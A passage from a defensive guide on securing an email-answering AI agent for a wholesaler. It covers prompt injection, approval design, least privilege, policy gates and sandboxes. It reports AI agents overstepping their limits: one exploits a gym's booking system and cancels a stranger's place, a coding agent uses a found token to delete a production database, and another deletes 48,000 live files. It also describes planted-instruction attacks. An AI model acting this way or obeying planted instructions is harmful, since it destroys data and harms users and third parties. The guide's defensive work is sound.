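The last two decisions are easy because answering complaints requires neither action. If an action is "not available", the agent's credentials must not permit it, because the model may not follow a prompt that forbids it. The firm enforces all these decisions in code outside the model.

### A goal met in an unintended way

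An incident in Australia in August 2026 shows how an agent can take an action that nobody thought to list. A man whom the press called Andrew asked his AI assistant, which ran on the agent program OpenClaw, to book his morning gym classes. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent got around the gym's limit on advance bookings and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list. The booking software did not properly check who was cancelling a place, and the agent "tested" this by cancelling the place of the customer at the head of the queue, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. When he asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, it said it could not add the customer back.

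Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. The evidence is thin. The story comes from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers doubted it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still responded with a public statement on 11 August. The statement cites the case as an example of specification gaming, where an agent achieves its objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user wanted.

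If the account is accurate, nobody attacked the agent and the request was innocent. No description of the assistant would have listed the ability to cancel a stranger's place, because that ability came from a missing check in someone else's software. The agent didn't learn that the cancellation was permanent until after making it.

The wholesaler could have the same problem if its order lookup used a login that can also write to the database. An agent trying to replace the café's smashed cases quickly might take stock set aside for another customer. To find such gaps, an engineer logs in to a copy of each system with the agent's credentials, tries to change things that belong to other customers, and adds any change that succeeds to the inventory. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories will usually refuse this kind of behaviour.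 The wholesaler runs a much smaller model, so it shouldn't count on a refusal.

### The lethal trifecta

The table scores actions one at a time, but some become more dangerous in combination. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", described the best-known case and warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the content that makes the agent fetch the private data and send it to the attacker.

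The wholesaler's agent has all three. A competitor could pose as a customer complaining about a late delivery and add a line asking the agent to include the prices three named cafés pay. The agent would read the email, query the database and put the prices in its reply. The attack doesn't require a flaw in the firm's software, and it would work even if the agent had no credit tool.

Removing the private data, the untrusted content or the outside channel stops the theft. Filters that look for planted instructions are a weaker defence. Willison distrusts products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the email until one version gets through. The wholesaler cannot give up untrusted content, since the agent's job is to answer strangers' email. It can limit the private data by letting the agent look up only the customer who wrote, and it can close the outside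 channel by holding each reply until a clerk has read it. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison says the outside channel is generally the easiest of the three to restrict.

That channel can be hard to spot, though. Willison describes a flaw from May 2026 in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let agents send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain images stored on outside websites, and when the user opened a message, the request for the image could carry stolen data to an attacker. A clerk who opens a draft to check it could cause the same leak before approving anything, so the wholesaler's approval screen shows drafts as plain text and loads nothing from outside.

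Willison (2025) acknowledges in *Prompt injection* that the trifecta covers only data theft. A firm can also lose money without any private data leaving it, for example if someone emails the agent and tricks it into issuing a $900 credit.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and also covers actions such as the credit. It lists three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
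- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering anything in another system, such as a customer's balance. Meta argues that, until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session. A session is a stretch of work that begins with an empty context. An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

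The wholesaler's agent needs all three, so the firm has to decide which one to restrict. It could drop [A] by accepting email only from known customers, but known customers are the ones who gain from a false credit, and thieves take over real mailboxes. Without [B], the agent could not look up an order. The firm therefore restricts [C], so the agent can read and look things up freely, but a person must approve every reply and credit. Scoring the actions separately in the table led to the same arrangement.

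The firm can also split the job into two sessions, one that reads email and one that issues credits. This helps only if nothing a stranger wrote reaches the second session. A free-text summary could carry a planted instruction across, whereas a form with just an order number and a count of damaged cases gives an attacker very little room to influence the second session.

Critics found problems with the rule within days. Meta's diagram had labelled every pair of properties "safe", and Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes any system that matters, so an agent without [B] can change things only in places like a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the wholesaler's credit ledger counts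 under [B] even if it holds nothing secret.

A commentary also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) raises the problem of separating untrusted email from private email in an inbox. The wholesaler's shared mailbox contains strangers' messages alongside other customers' disputes and suppliers' invoices, so an agent that can only read that mailbox and send email already has all three properties. Cutting off its access to the order database would not fix this. Giving the agent one conversation at a time, with no search across the mailbox, would remove most of the problem.

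Neither framework addresses ordinary mistakes. Meta lists agent mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges among the dangers its rule does not cover. An agent that read only messages from the firm's own staff would satisfy the rule and could still credit $3,400 for 12 broken cases. Most of the harmful incidents Wang and colleagues counted had no attacker, so a firm relying on either framework alone would be guarding against attacks, the less common problem.

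### Who approves, and what they see

For the wholesaler, both frameworks and the table rely on a clerk to read a screen and press a button. The protection this gives depends on details that firms often do not plan.

The firm, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say explicitly. Otherwise, someone could send an email that tricks the agent into treating a credit as routine. Fatouros and colleagues would have a person review any action that is high-impact, irreversible or low-confidence. The wholesaler could use the agent's stated confidence to send extra cases to a clerk, but never to exempt a case from review.

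The approver should be someone who knows the orders. A clerk can probably tell whether 12 smashed cases out of 40 is plausible for that carrier, but an engineer can't. If no clerk is on duty, the request waits. The joint guide also advises assigning responsibility for errors clearly, so the harness records who approved each action.

The screen should show the action itself, taken from the tool call, because the agent's description of it may be wrong. For the café's complaint the clerk needs to see:

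- the customer's original email, with the claim of 12 broken cases;
- the order, fetched by the harness directly from the database: 40 cases at $85;
- the exact credit, and its share of the order: $1,020, or 30%;
- any other credits to this customer in the past few months;
- the full text of the reply and the address it will go to;
- whether the firm can still reverse the action afterwards.

Placing these facts side by side shows that a $3,400 credit is 100% of an order that was 30% damaged. The agent's explanation comes last or is left out, because a planted email can influence it. Fatouros and colleagues follow a similar principle. In their worked example, an agent flags a request for a €184,000 transfer as possibly coming from someone impersonating a client. Its report lists the message, the security alert and the client's usual writing style as evidence. It also lists every tool call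 and marks the proposed actions as reversible.

Once the clerk approves an action, the harness carries out exactly what was on the screen. If the agent changes the amount or wording, the clerk has to approve the action again.

### How attention fades

The best measurements come from programmers who supervise Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone proves little, and Anthropic also ran an experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

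An automated check, in which a classifier reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier had let through, so adding human review to the automated check would have raised the total only to 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on someone else's project, so they had nothing to lose. A clerk who knows the café and the price of a case may judge a request considerably better than a programmer reading one more command. Willison (2026) finds the evidence of fatigue convincing but points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. In another test Willison recounts, the check allowed a malicious program to start and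 then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it.

People also switch approval off when it annoys them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The wholesaler's screen has no "don't ask again" button. But when the coding agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read more carefully when they are asked to approve more at once, less often.

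The wholesaler can estimate its own load. Suppose 200 emails a day need a reply and 30 of those also involve a credit. If the harness asked before every tool call, the clerks would face 200 reads, 200 lookups, 200 replies and 30 credits, or 630 requests a day. With the table's decisions, and with a credit and its reply on the same screen, they face 200. At one minute for an ordinary reply and three for a reply with a credit, the daily work is

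170 × 1 + 30 × 3 = 260 minutes, or 4 hours and 20 minutes.

One clerk handling all the approvals over an eight-hour day would reach the fiftieth after two hours. Three clerks would handle about 67 each and reach their fiftieth after six hours. Splitting the approvals into short sittings may help, though Anthropic's study did not test whether a break restores attention.

Suppose also that one credit in 50 is wrong, or three in a five-day week. If the clerks noticed errors at the testers' average rate, two or all three would still go out. Approval is therefore worth having only alongside automatic limits. A few lines of code can compare the credit with the number of damaged cases times the price, and would stop the $3,400 credit before a clerk saw it.

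The firm can also copy the experiment. Once a day the harness adds a deliberately wrong credit to the queue and records whether the clerk rejects it. The harness never issues this credit, even if the clerk approves it. After a month the wholesaler has about 20 results from its own staff using its own screen. If the clerks have missed more than a few, the firm needs fewer approvals, a clearer screen or a lower cap on credits.

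### Low-risk tasks only?

Taken literally, the joint guide's advice to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks rules out the wholesaler's project, because customers' email and negotiated prices are sensitive even if the agent never handles credits. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest looking for solutions that need no agent. A web form for damage claims, with fields for the order number and number of broken cases, might let ordinary software handle much of the wholesaler's mail.

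But the same guide recommends human approval before any high-impact action, which would be unnecessary if agents only did low-risk work. It seems to be written on the assumption that firms will also give agents riskier work, and it describes how they can do so with less danger.

Supporters of wider use cite results like Anthropic's. Its automated check did better than human reviewers, and in an outside evaluation none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its models with the check on. Garner Health, which has 550 employees, made this mode the default for everyone. Supporters also argue that if people approve nearly everything anyway, requiring their approval slows the work without making it safer.

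That argument is fairly strong for programming with a vendor's model, but much weaker for the wholesaler. The tests covered Claude models together with Anthropic's classifier, and the wholesaler has neither. Programmers can usually review and reverse a code change before customers depend on it, but no one can take back a sent email. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

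The wholesaler can also get most of the time savings without giving the agent full autonomy. If a clerk needs six minutes to look up an order and write a reply, 200 emails take 20 hours a day. If the agent drafts the replies and clerks approve them, the work takes 4 hours and 20 minutes. Dropping approval would save only those remaining hours, and it would allow the agent to move money in response to strangers' emails without supervision. Even if checking took twice as long as estimated, the clerks would still save more than 11 hours a day.

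A firm this size can reasonably read "low-risk" in the agencies' advice as applying to each action the agent takes alone, rather than to the whole job. The wholesaler still departs from the "non-sensitive" half of the advice, because its agent reads private data from the first day. A director should accept that departure in writing, with the action inventory attached. The firm can give the agent more freedom later, once it has its own records of how often the clerks corrected a draft or refused a credit.

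## Limiting permissions and credentials

An action inventory protects a firm only if the agent cannot take the actions the firm has withheld. In April 2026, a small software company lost its production database because a coding agent found a credential with far broader permissions than anyone at the company knew.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent destroyed the company's production data, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane.

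1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the cloud provider Railway.
2. It went looking for an API token, a string that works as a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The company had created this token to add and remove web domains.
3. The token also worked for every other operation on the account, including deleting storage.
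4. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's system asked for no confirmation and carried it out.
5. The volume held the production database and its backups, and both were gone within nine seconds.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. Crane's team restored it and helped the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. Railway eventually recovered everything, according to its reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

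Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens limit where a program can act but not which operations it can perform there, so a program with a project token might still have been able to delete the volume.

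Crane believed that all the recent backups had been deleted with the volume, but Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site and that the deletion made backups look unavailable. Railway knew that the request was dangerous. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a deletion on 13 April, a Railway employee told another customer that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to the dashboard. Railway extended the window to the API after the PocketOS deletion (Railway, 2026).

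TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure, whereas Crane describes a staging task. The two accounts are compatible because the token let an agent working in staging change production.

A different control could have stopped the damage at each step.

| What happened | What would have stopped it | The wholesaler's version |
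|---|---|---|
| The agent tried to work around a credential problem | The harness ends the task and calls a person | If a login fails, the case goes to a clerk and an engineer gets an alert |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | No secrets in any file the agent can read | Only the harness can read the passwords |
| A token for domains could delete storage | A credential that covers one job and then expires | The credit credential can issue credits and nothing else |
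| One request deleted production data | A gate that holds destructive actions for approval | A clerk approves every credit |
| Railway deleted the volume immediately | A delay during which the owner can cancel | Customers can spend a credit only from the next day |
| The backups went with the data | Backups stored somewhere else | The same |

Limiting the agent's own account would not have been enough, because the token it found had its own permissions. A gate that checked only the agent's named tools could also have failed, because the agent sent its request from a command line. The wholesaler's agent has no command line, and the engineers should not give it one.

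### Why a prompt is not a permission

PocketOS had safety rules in its project settings, and Cursor had its own. The rule that the agent later quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover what the agent did. Crane concludes that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing". If the token had lacked permission to delete storage, the deletion would have failed however the model interpreted the rule.

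A model reads the instructions in its prompt as text, just as it reads an email, so a persuasive email can lead it to ignore them. A separate program checks permissions, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the email is. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that if a model correctly denies access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. If someone sends the agent 100 differently worded emails, each with an independent 1% chance of getting past the model, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

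In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) prompted three current models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra) to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model then judged 150 cases five times. Together, the models allowed the operation in 78.1% of their decisions on openly dangerous operations.

That figure overstates the danger for a firm with clerks on duty, because Jing counted a model's request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an unattended agent would approve its own request. The models' inconsistency is harder to discount, because even at the setting that minimises randomness, they gave the same answer in all five runs for only 49% to 71% of cases.

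The wholesaler should still describe the limits in the prompt so that the model wastes fewer calls, but code or the agent's credentials must also enforce every limit.

### Identities and credentials

These controls follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program or person only the access a task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it.

The wholesaler first creates an account for the agent in each system and never gives it a clerk's login. If something goes wrong, an engineer can disable the agent without locking out any staff, and the records show which actions the agent took. The test copy of the agent has separate accounts that don't work on the live systems. If the firm later runs a second agent to reorder stock, that agent gets its own accounts.

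Credentials should be narrow and short-lived. The Cloud Security Alliance's draft *Agent Identity Governance Framework*, which Jing cites, proposes granting access when a task needs it, for a stated purpose, with a limited scope and an expiry time. When the café's complaint arrives, the wholesaler's harness requests a token that can read only the café's orders and expires after ten minutes. A thief who copied the token could read only those orders, for at most ten minutes.

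Some accounting programs may offer only one key, with full access. In that case, the engineers can write a small service that holds the key and accepts only requests to issue credits. The harness can use this service but has no access to the key.

Passwords and other secrets should never be in the model's context. The model writes the tool call and the harness adds the password afterwards, so a planted email can't cause the model to copy the password into a reply. Error messages need care because some programs print the whole failed request, including the key, which the harness would then add to the context. Engineers should also search the server for keys in old scripts and settings files. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored its token if anyone had known what the token could do.

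Access should be read-only unless a task requires more. The wholesaler's order lookup uses a database login that can read order numbers, dates, quantities and prices, but can't change anything. This protects the records from damage, but someone could still steal data by getting the agent to include it in a reply.

The harness should also check the rights of whoever is behind each request. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a smart-home agent that serves an owner and guests. Guests may leave messages, but only the owner may open the front door. The test combined an owner's request to read the guests' messages with an attacker's instruction to open the door. The agent had the right to open the door, and nothing checked whether the guest did. The attack remained practical even against SecAlign, a defence that trains the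 model itself to resist planted instructions.

For the wholesaler, the person behind a request is usually the customer who sent the email, and a customer may see only their own orders. The harness therefore identifies the customer from the mail system's record of the sender and ignores any name or account number in the email's text. Senders can forge an address, so a message that fails the mail server's authenticity checks goes straight to a clerk. Likewise, a clerk who can issue credits of up to $500 under their own login must not be able to approve one for $1,020 through the agent.

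### Limits on amounts and rates

Approvals can fail because a tired clerk approves a request without checking it or because the harness has a bug. Limits on amounts and rates cap the loss when that happens.

The simplest improvement is to stop the model from setting the credit amount. The wholesaler's engineers change the credit tool so that the model enters an order number and a count of damaged cases, and the harness multiplies the count by the price in the database. The model can still misread the count, but it can no longer credit $3,400 for 12 cases.

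The engineers then look at last year's records. Suppose 95% of credits were below $1,500. With that as the cap, a clerk would issue one or two of the day's 30 credits by hand under their own login.

The firm limits the total value of credits as well as the size of each one. With only a cap on each credit, an agent that issued 40 credits of $1,500 an hour from six in the evening until eight in the morning would give away $840,000 without exceeding the cap. If credits normally come to about $6,000 a day, a limit of $9,000 in any 24 hours allows for days with more credits than usual and keeps the worst overnight loss at $9,000. A monthly limit for each customer stops someone from splitting a large false claim into many small ones.

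These totals have to stay correct when two credits arrive at once. If the day's total is $8,500 and two $400 credits are checked at the same moment, each looks acceptable, but together they exceed the limit. The gate should finish one credit before it starts the next. It should also take its totals from the accounting database, not a log file. When Jing had two programs write to the same log at once, 9.7% of the entries disappeared. With eight programs the loss was 31%, and it fell to zero only after Jing added a lock.

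### A policy gate for the credit tool

A policy gate is code between the model and the tools that allows, refuses or holds each tool call according to fixed rules. Every call has to pass through it.

1. The harness reads the model's tool call and splits it into a tool name and arguments. It refuses anything malformed.
2. The gate looks up the relevant facts in the firm's own systems, because the model's account of them may be wrong.
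3. It applies the rules that refuse a call before any rule that could let it through. If no rule covers the call, the gate refuses it.
4. If the action needs approval, the gate holds the call and shows it to a clerk.
5. After approval, the gate checks everything again, and the harness uses its own credential to carry out the action.
6. The model receives the result, or a short reason for the refusal, and continues.

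The rules for the wholesaler's credit tool fit on one screen:

```
issue_credit(order_id, damaged_cases):

  order    = find order_id in the order database
  customer = sender of this email, as the mail system recorded it
  amount   = damaged_cases * order.price_per_case

  REFUSE if the order does not exist
  REFUSE if order.customer is not customer
  REFUSE if damaged_cases is not a whole number from 1 to order.cases
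  REFUSE if amount > $1,500
  REFUSE if amount + earlier credits on this order > order.total
  REFUSE if amount + customer's credits in past 30 days > $3,000
  REFUSE if amount + agent's credits in past 24 hours > $9,000
  HOLD for a clerk

after a clerk approves:
  REFUSE if this clerk may not issue credits of this size
  REFUSE if the approval is used, over 10 minutes old,
         or was given for different values
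  repeat every REFUSE check above
  mark the approval as used
  book the credit
```

The café's claim for 12 cases at $85 each totals $1,020, passes every check and goes to a clerk. If the model misreads the email and enters 40 cases, the gate rejects the $3,400 total. If a competitor posing as a customer asks for a credit on the café's order, the gate rejects the request because the sender does not match the order.

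The gate can't detect a plausible lie. If the café broke ten of the cases itself, or made up the breakage, its claim still passes every rule. Only a clerk who knows the café, or a photograph of the damage, can help detect the lie.

Jing's first version lacked the rules on reused and altered approvals, and in tests an agent could get approval for one file, replace the file's contents and have the new contents run. Another version let an agent reuse an old approval, and blocked only 77.8% of such attempts until approvals were limited to a single use. None of the system's four defects was found in a design review. One of them, a programming error, made the system refuse every request of certain kinds, so it looked stricter. The wholesaler's engineers should therefore attack their own gate on a copy of the accounting system, for example by submitting an approval twice or changing the number of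 cases after a clerk has approved it.

### How much protection a gate gives

Jing's September 2026 study has some of the most detailed measurements of this kind of design. The system divides duties among a planner that drafts actions, a gate that checks them, an executor that carries out the ones the gate approves and an auditor that reviews the records. The tested agent could run commands on a Windows computer. The 313 test cases were 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden command, 31 attempts to tamper with approvals and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rule file.

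The main measure was the share of disguised commands that got through, leaving out five that could never have run.

| Set-up | Disguised commands that got through |
|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% |
| A gate that inspects the text of commands | 43.6% |
| All four roles, with approvals | 30.8% |
| The same, inside a sandbox | 7.7% |

Much of the improvement came from the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent's code can reach. Commands were hard for the gate to check because the same action can be written in many ways on a command line. The wholesaler's gate checks an order number and a count, which is easier.

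The 7.7% comes mostly from a model of how the sandbox should behave. Jing also actually ran 94 of the commands, and of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect. The two rates are close, but the five were not the ones the model had predicted, and one of them deleted a file on another drive that the sandbox should have protected. Jing designed both the system and the test, so an outside team might find more weaknesses.

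However, the full set-up wrongly blocked six of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. If the wholesaler's controls blocked the same share of its 200 emails a day, clerks would have to handle about 22 by hand. At six minutes each, that would take 2 hours and 13 minutes a day, reducing the 15 hours and 40 minutes the agent would otherwise save. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 54 tasks, and Jing's range of 5.2% to 22.2% corresponds to about 1 to 4.5 hours of manual work a day.

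That would be annoying but tolerable, and the wholesaler can probably do better. All six failures occurred because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of permitted folders, so the gate approved tasks that the sandbox then blocked. The gate did not wrongly refuse any tasks. A firm can avoid most such failures by using a single list for both the gate and the sandbox.

### Least privilege when the task is a sentence

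Fixed rules work for the credit tool because the engineers know in advance what a credit should look like. Many agents get their tasks in ordinary language, which makes it much harder to specify the minimum access they need.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent with a phone app. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check the list against the code. An agent has no such code, and the permissions it needs depend on the task. If a user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, it should only be able to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change while the agent's context already contains text from strangers. Clearing the context would be safe, but the agent would lose its work.

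Ji and colleagues define a privilege escalation as any action outside *T_q*, the smallest set of actions that fulfils a request *q*. This definition is clear but hard to apply, because usually nobody can write down *T_q* before the agent starts work.

Planted instructions are also more likely to succeed when the user's request is vague. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted tasks by how much the user left open and attacked an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini. A standard planted instruction succeeded in 43% of cases when the user had specified everything, 64% when the agent had to find a detail, such as the amount of a bill, and 88% when the user had left the action itself open, as in "do everything on my to-do list". A request to "deal with this customer's email" also leaves the action open.

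### Progent and CaMeL

Two research systems try to work out narrow permissions for each task. The first, *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), has a language model read the user's request and write rules that allow or forbid particular tool calls and arguments. Ordinary code then enforces the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

The rules can change as the agent learns more. New rules take effect automatically only if they allow no call that the current rules block. A solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, checks this. Any update that would allow a new call needs approval, so even if a planted email fools the model that writes the rules, it cannot add a permission unnoticed. Only 6% of updates in the tests needed approval. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9%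 to 1.0%, even when all updates were approved automatically.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, also controls where data can go. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it uses two models. One receives only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails, but has no tools and can only return values, such as an order number. An interpreter runs the plan, labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels before each tool call. An instruction planted in the untrusted material cannot add a step to the plan, though it can still falsify a value.

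Ma and colleagues tested both systems with DeepSeek V4-Flash, an open-weight model, on 57 AgentDojo tasks. They used the standard attack and then one that a model had repeatedly rewritten to get past each defence.

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Standard attack succeeds | Adapted attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| Progent | 78.9% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| CaMeL | 38.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

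The adapted attack did worse against the undefended model because the researchers did not let it reuse the standard wording. CaMeL was the safest, but it reduced the number of completed tasks by more than half. Progent's effect on task completion depends heavily on the kind of work. On more open-ended tasks, an agent running GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% without a defence and 6.7% with Progent.

CaMeL also takes work to set up. Its planning model writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so engineers must document every tool's output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this a modest, one-time job. Writing good data rules is harder. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against attacks that plant false data. These succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence. The two-model design alone reduced this to 25.0%, and adding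 ordinary data rules only lowered it to 23.1%. The strictest version, which also tracks indirect influence from untrusted data, reduced it to zero.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent checks tool calls but does not address attacks on the text an agent writes. For example, a rule that replies may go only to the café would not stop a reply from promising a full refund.

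Both systems also assume that the person making the request is honest, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this assumption among CaMeL's main gaps. The assumption matters at the wholesaler because each case starts with an email from outside. If an engineer passed that email to either system as the user's request, the system would build its rules or plan around whatever the sender wanted. The trusted request has to be the firm's own standing instruction, with the email treated as untrusted data.

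The wholesaler doesn't need either system to start with. Its agent does the same few jobs every day, so the engineers can write the permissions by hand. They define damage claims, late deliveries and invoice questions as separate types of case. The agent can look up the sender's orders and draft a reply for all three, but it can use the credit tool only for damage claims. Cases of any other type go to a clerk. The model chooses the type, so an email can trick it into treating a late delivery as a damage claim. The sender could then get no more than a customer with broken goods could, which is a capped credit that a clerk still has to approve.

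## Sandboxing code and restricting network access

A policy gate can't check for everything a script might do, so an agent that writes and runs code also needs a sandbox that limits which files, processes and network addresses the code can reach. The wholesaler's agent doesn't write code, but its software opens files from strangers, so the firm needs a small sandbox too.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

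In September 2026 a developer reported that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to copy the files that needed repair, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went well, and the last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

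Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, describes how the agent wrote a new script to delete the old mirror because the existing script could not update it in place. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk, in this case to the live project. The script followed them and deleted the files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The script also damaged the folder where the program Git keeps the project's history, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere.

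The story relies on the developer's own account. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* took it from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of the loss. A month earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* described a similar accident.

Whether a sandbox would have saved the files depends on which folders it let commands change. Claude Code's built-in sandbox lets commands write only inside the working folder. If that folder had held both the mirror and the live project, the sandbox would have allowed every deletion. The developer was also using Windows, where the sandbox works only inside WSL2, a Linux environment within Windows.

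The system in *Steerability via constraints* (2026) gives the agent a read-only view of the source files and has it work on its own clone. Under this stricter arrangement, the same script would have hit an error at the first live file, and only the 7,332 files it was supposed to delete would have been lost. Software that checks file paths also has to find out where a link leads before allowing the path, because, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns, a link inside a permitted folder can point outside it.

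### What a sandbox has to limit

A sandbox for an agent needs limits of five kinds:

- **Files:** which ones the code can read, and which it can change or delete.
- **Processes:** which other programs the code can see, stop or start. The limits have to cover every program that the first one starts, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says its sandbox does, or a script could escape them by launching another script.
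- **Network:** which addresses the code can contact, both on the internet and inside the firm.
- **Computing resources:** how much memory, processor time and disk space the code can use.
- **Time:** how long it can run before something outside the sandbox stops it.

File and network limits depend on each other. Code that can read a password file and reach the internet can send the passwords out, and code with unrestricted write access may be able to change the settings that limit its network access.

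### Four levels of isolation

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and a program has to go through it to open a file, start another program or send data. Levels of isolation differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel the agent's code can reach.

On Linux, Bubblewrap can give a single program a reduced view of the file system, and seccomp can block chosen kinds of request to the kernel. The program still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in how the kernel handles a permitted request could let the program escape. A container, which packages a program with its own file tree and its own view of processes and network, has the same weakness.

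gVisor places a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's requests, so an attacker would normally have to get through gVisor before attacking the host's kernel.

A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own complete kernel. Code that takes over this kernel still has to break through the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the microVM. *SideKernel* (2026) notes that Amazon's cloud runs some of its services in microVMs made with the program Firecracker, and that E2B and Vercel, which rent out sandboxes for agents, also use Firecracker microVMs.

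| Level | What it shares with the host | What it stops | Start-up time | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap and seccomp | The kernel | Access to files and networks outside the rules | About 30 ms | Rules for each program |
| Container | The kernel | Much the same, with a separate file tree | About 300 ms | An image to rebuild after each security fix |
| gVisor | The kernel, but mostly out of direct reach | Most attacks on the host's kernel | About 200 ms | As for a container, plus some incompatible programs |
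| MicroVM | The hardware and the virtual machine monitor | Attacks on the host's kernel from inside | About 100 ms | A second kernel to patch, and a server that supports virtual machines |

The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*. They built a competing tool that starts in about 6 ms, so they have a reason to stress the delay. The delay matters for a coding agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute, but the wholesaler handles 200 emails a day, so even 300 ms for each would add only one minute a day.

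After start-up, the slowdown from sandboxing depends on the workload. In Wang and Zheng's test, a database in a Docker container handled about 76% as many requests as it did outside one. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 ms to each new connection and 20% to 40% to the time for reading files in sequence. The models in that system took 500 to 3,000 ms to answer, so users would hardly notice the added delay.

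Isolation also hides what happens inside the sandbox. When Anthropic put its office agent, Claude Cowork, in a virtual machine, corporate customers found that their security software could no longer monitor the agent. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event records afterwards, but concedes that these don't replace live monitoring.

### A reasonable minimum

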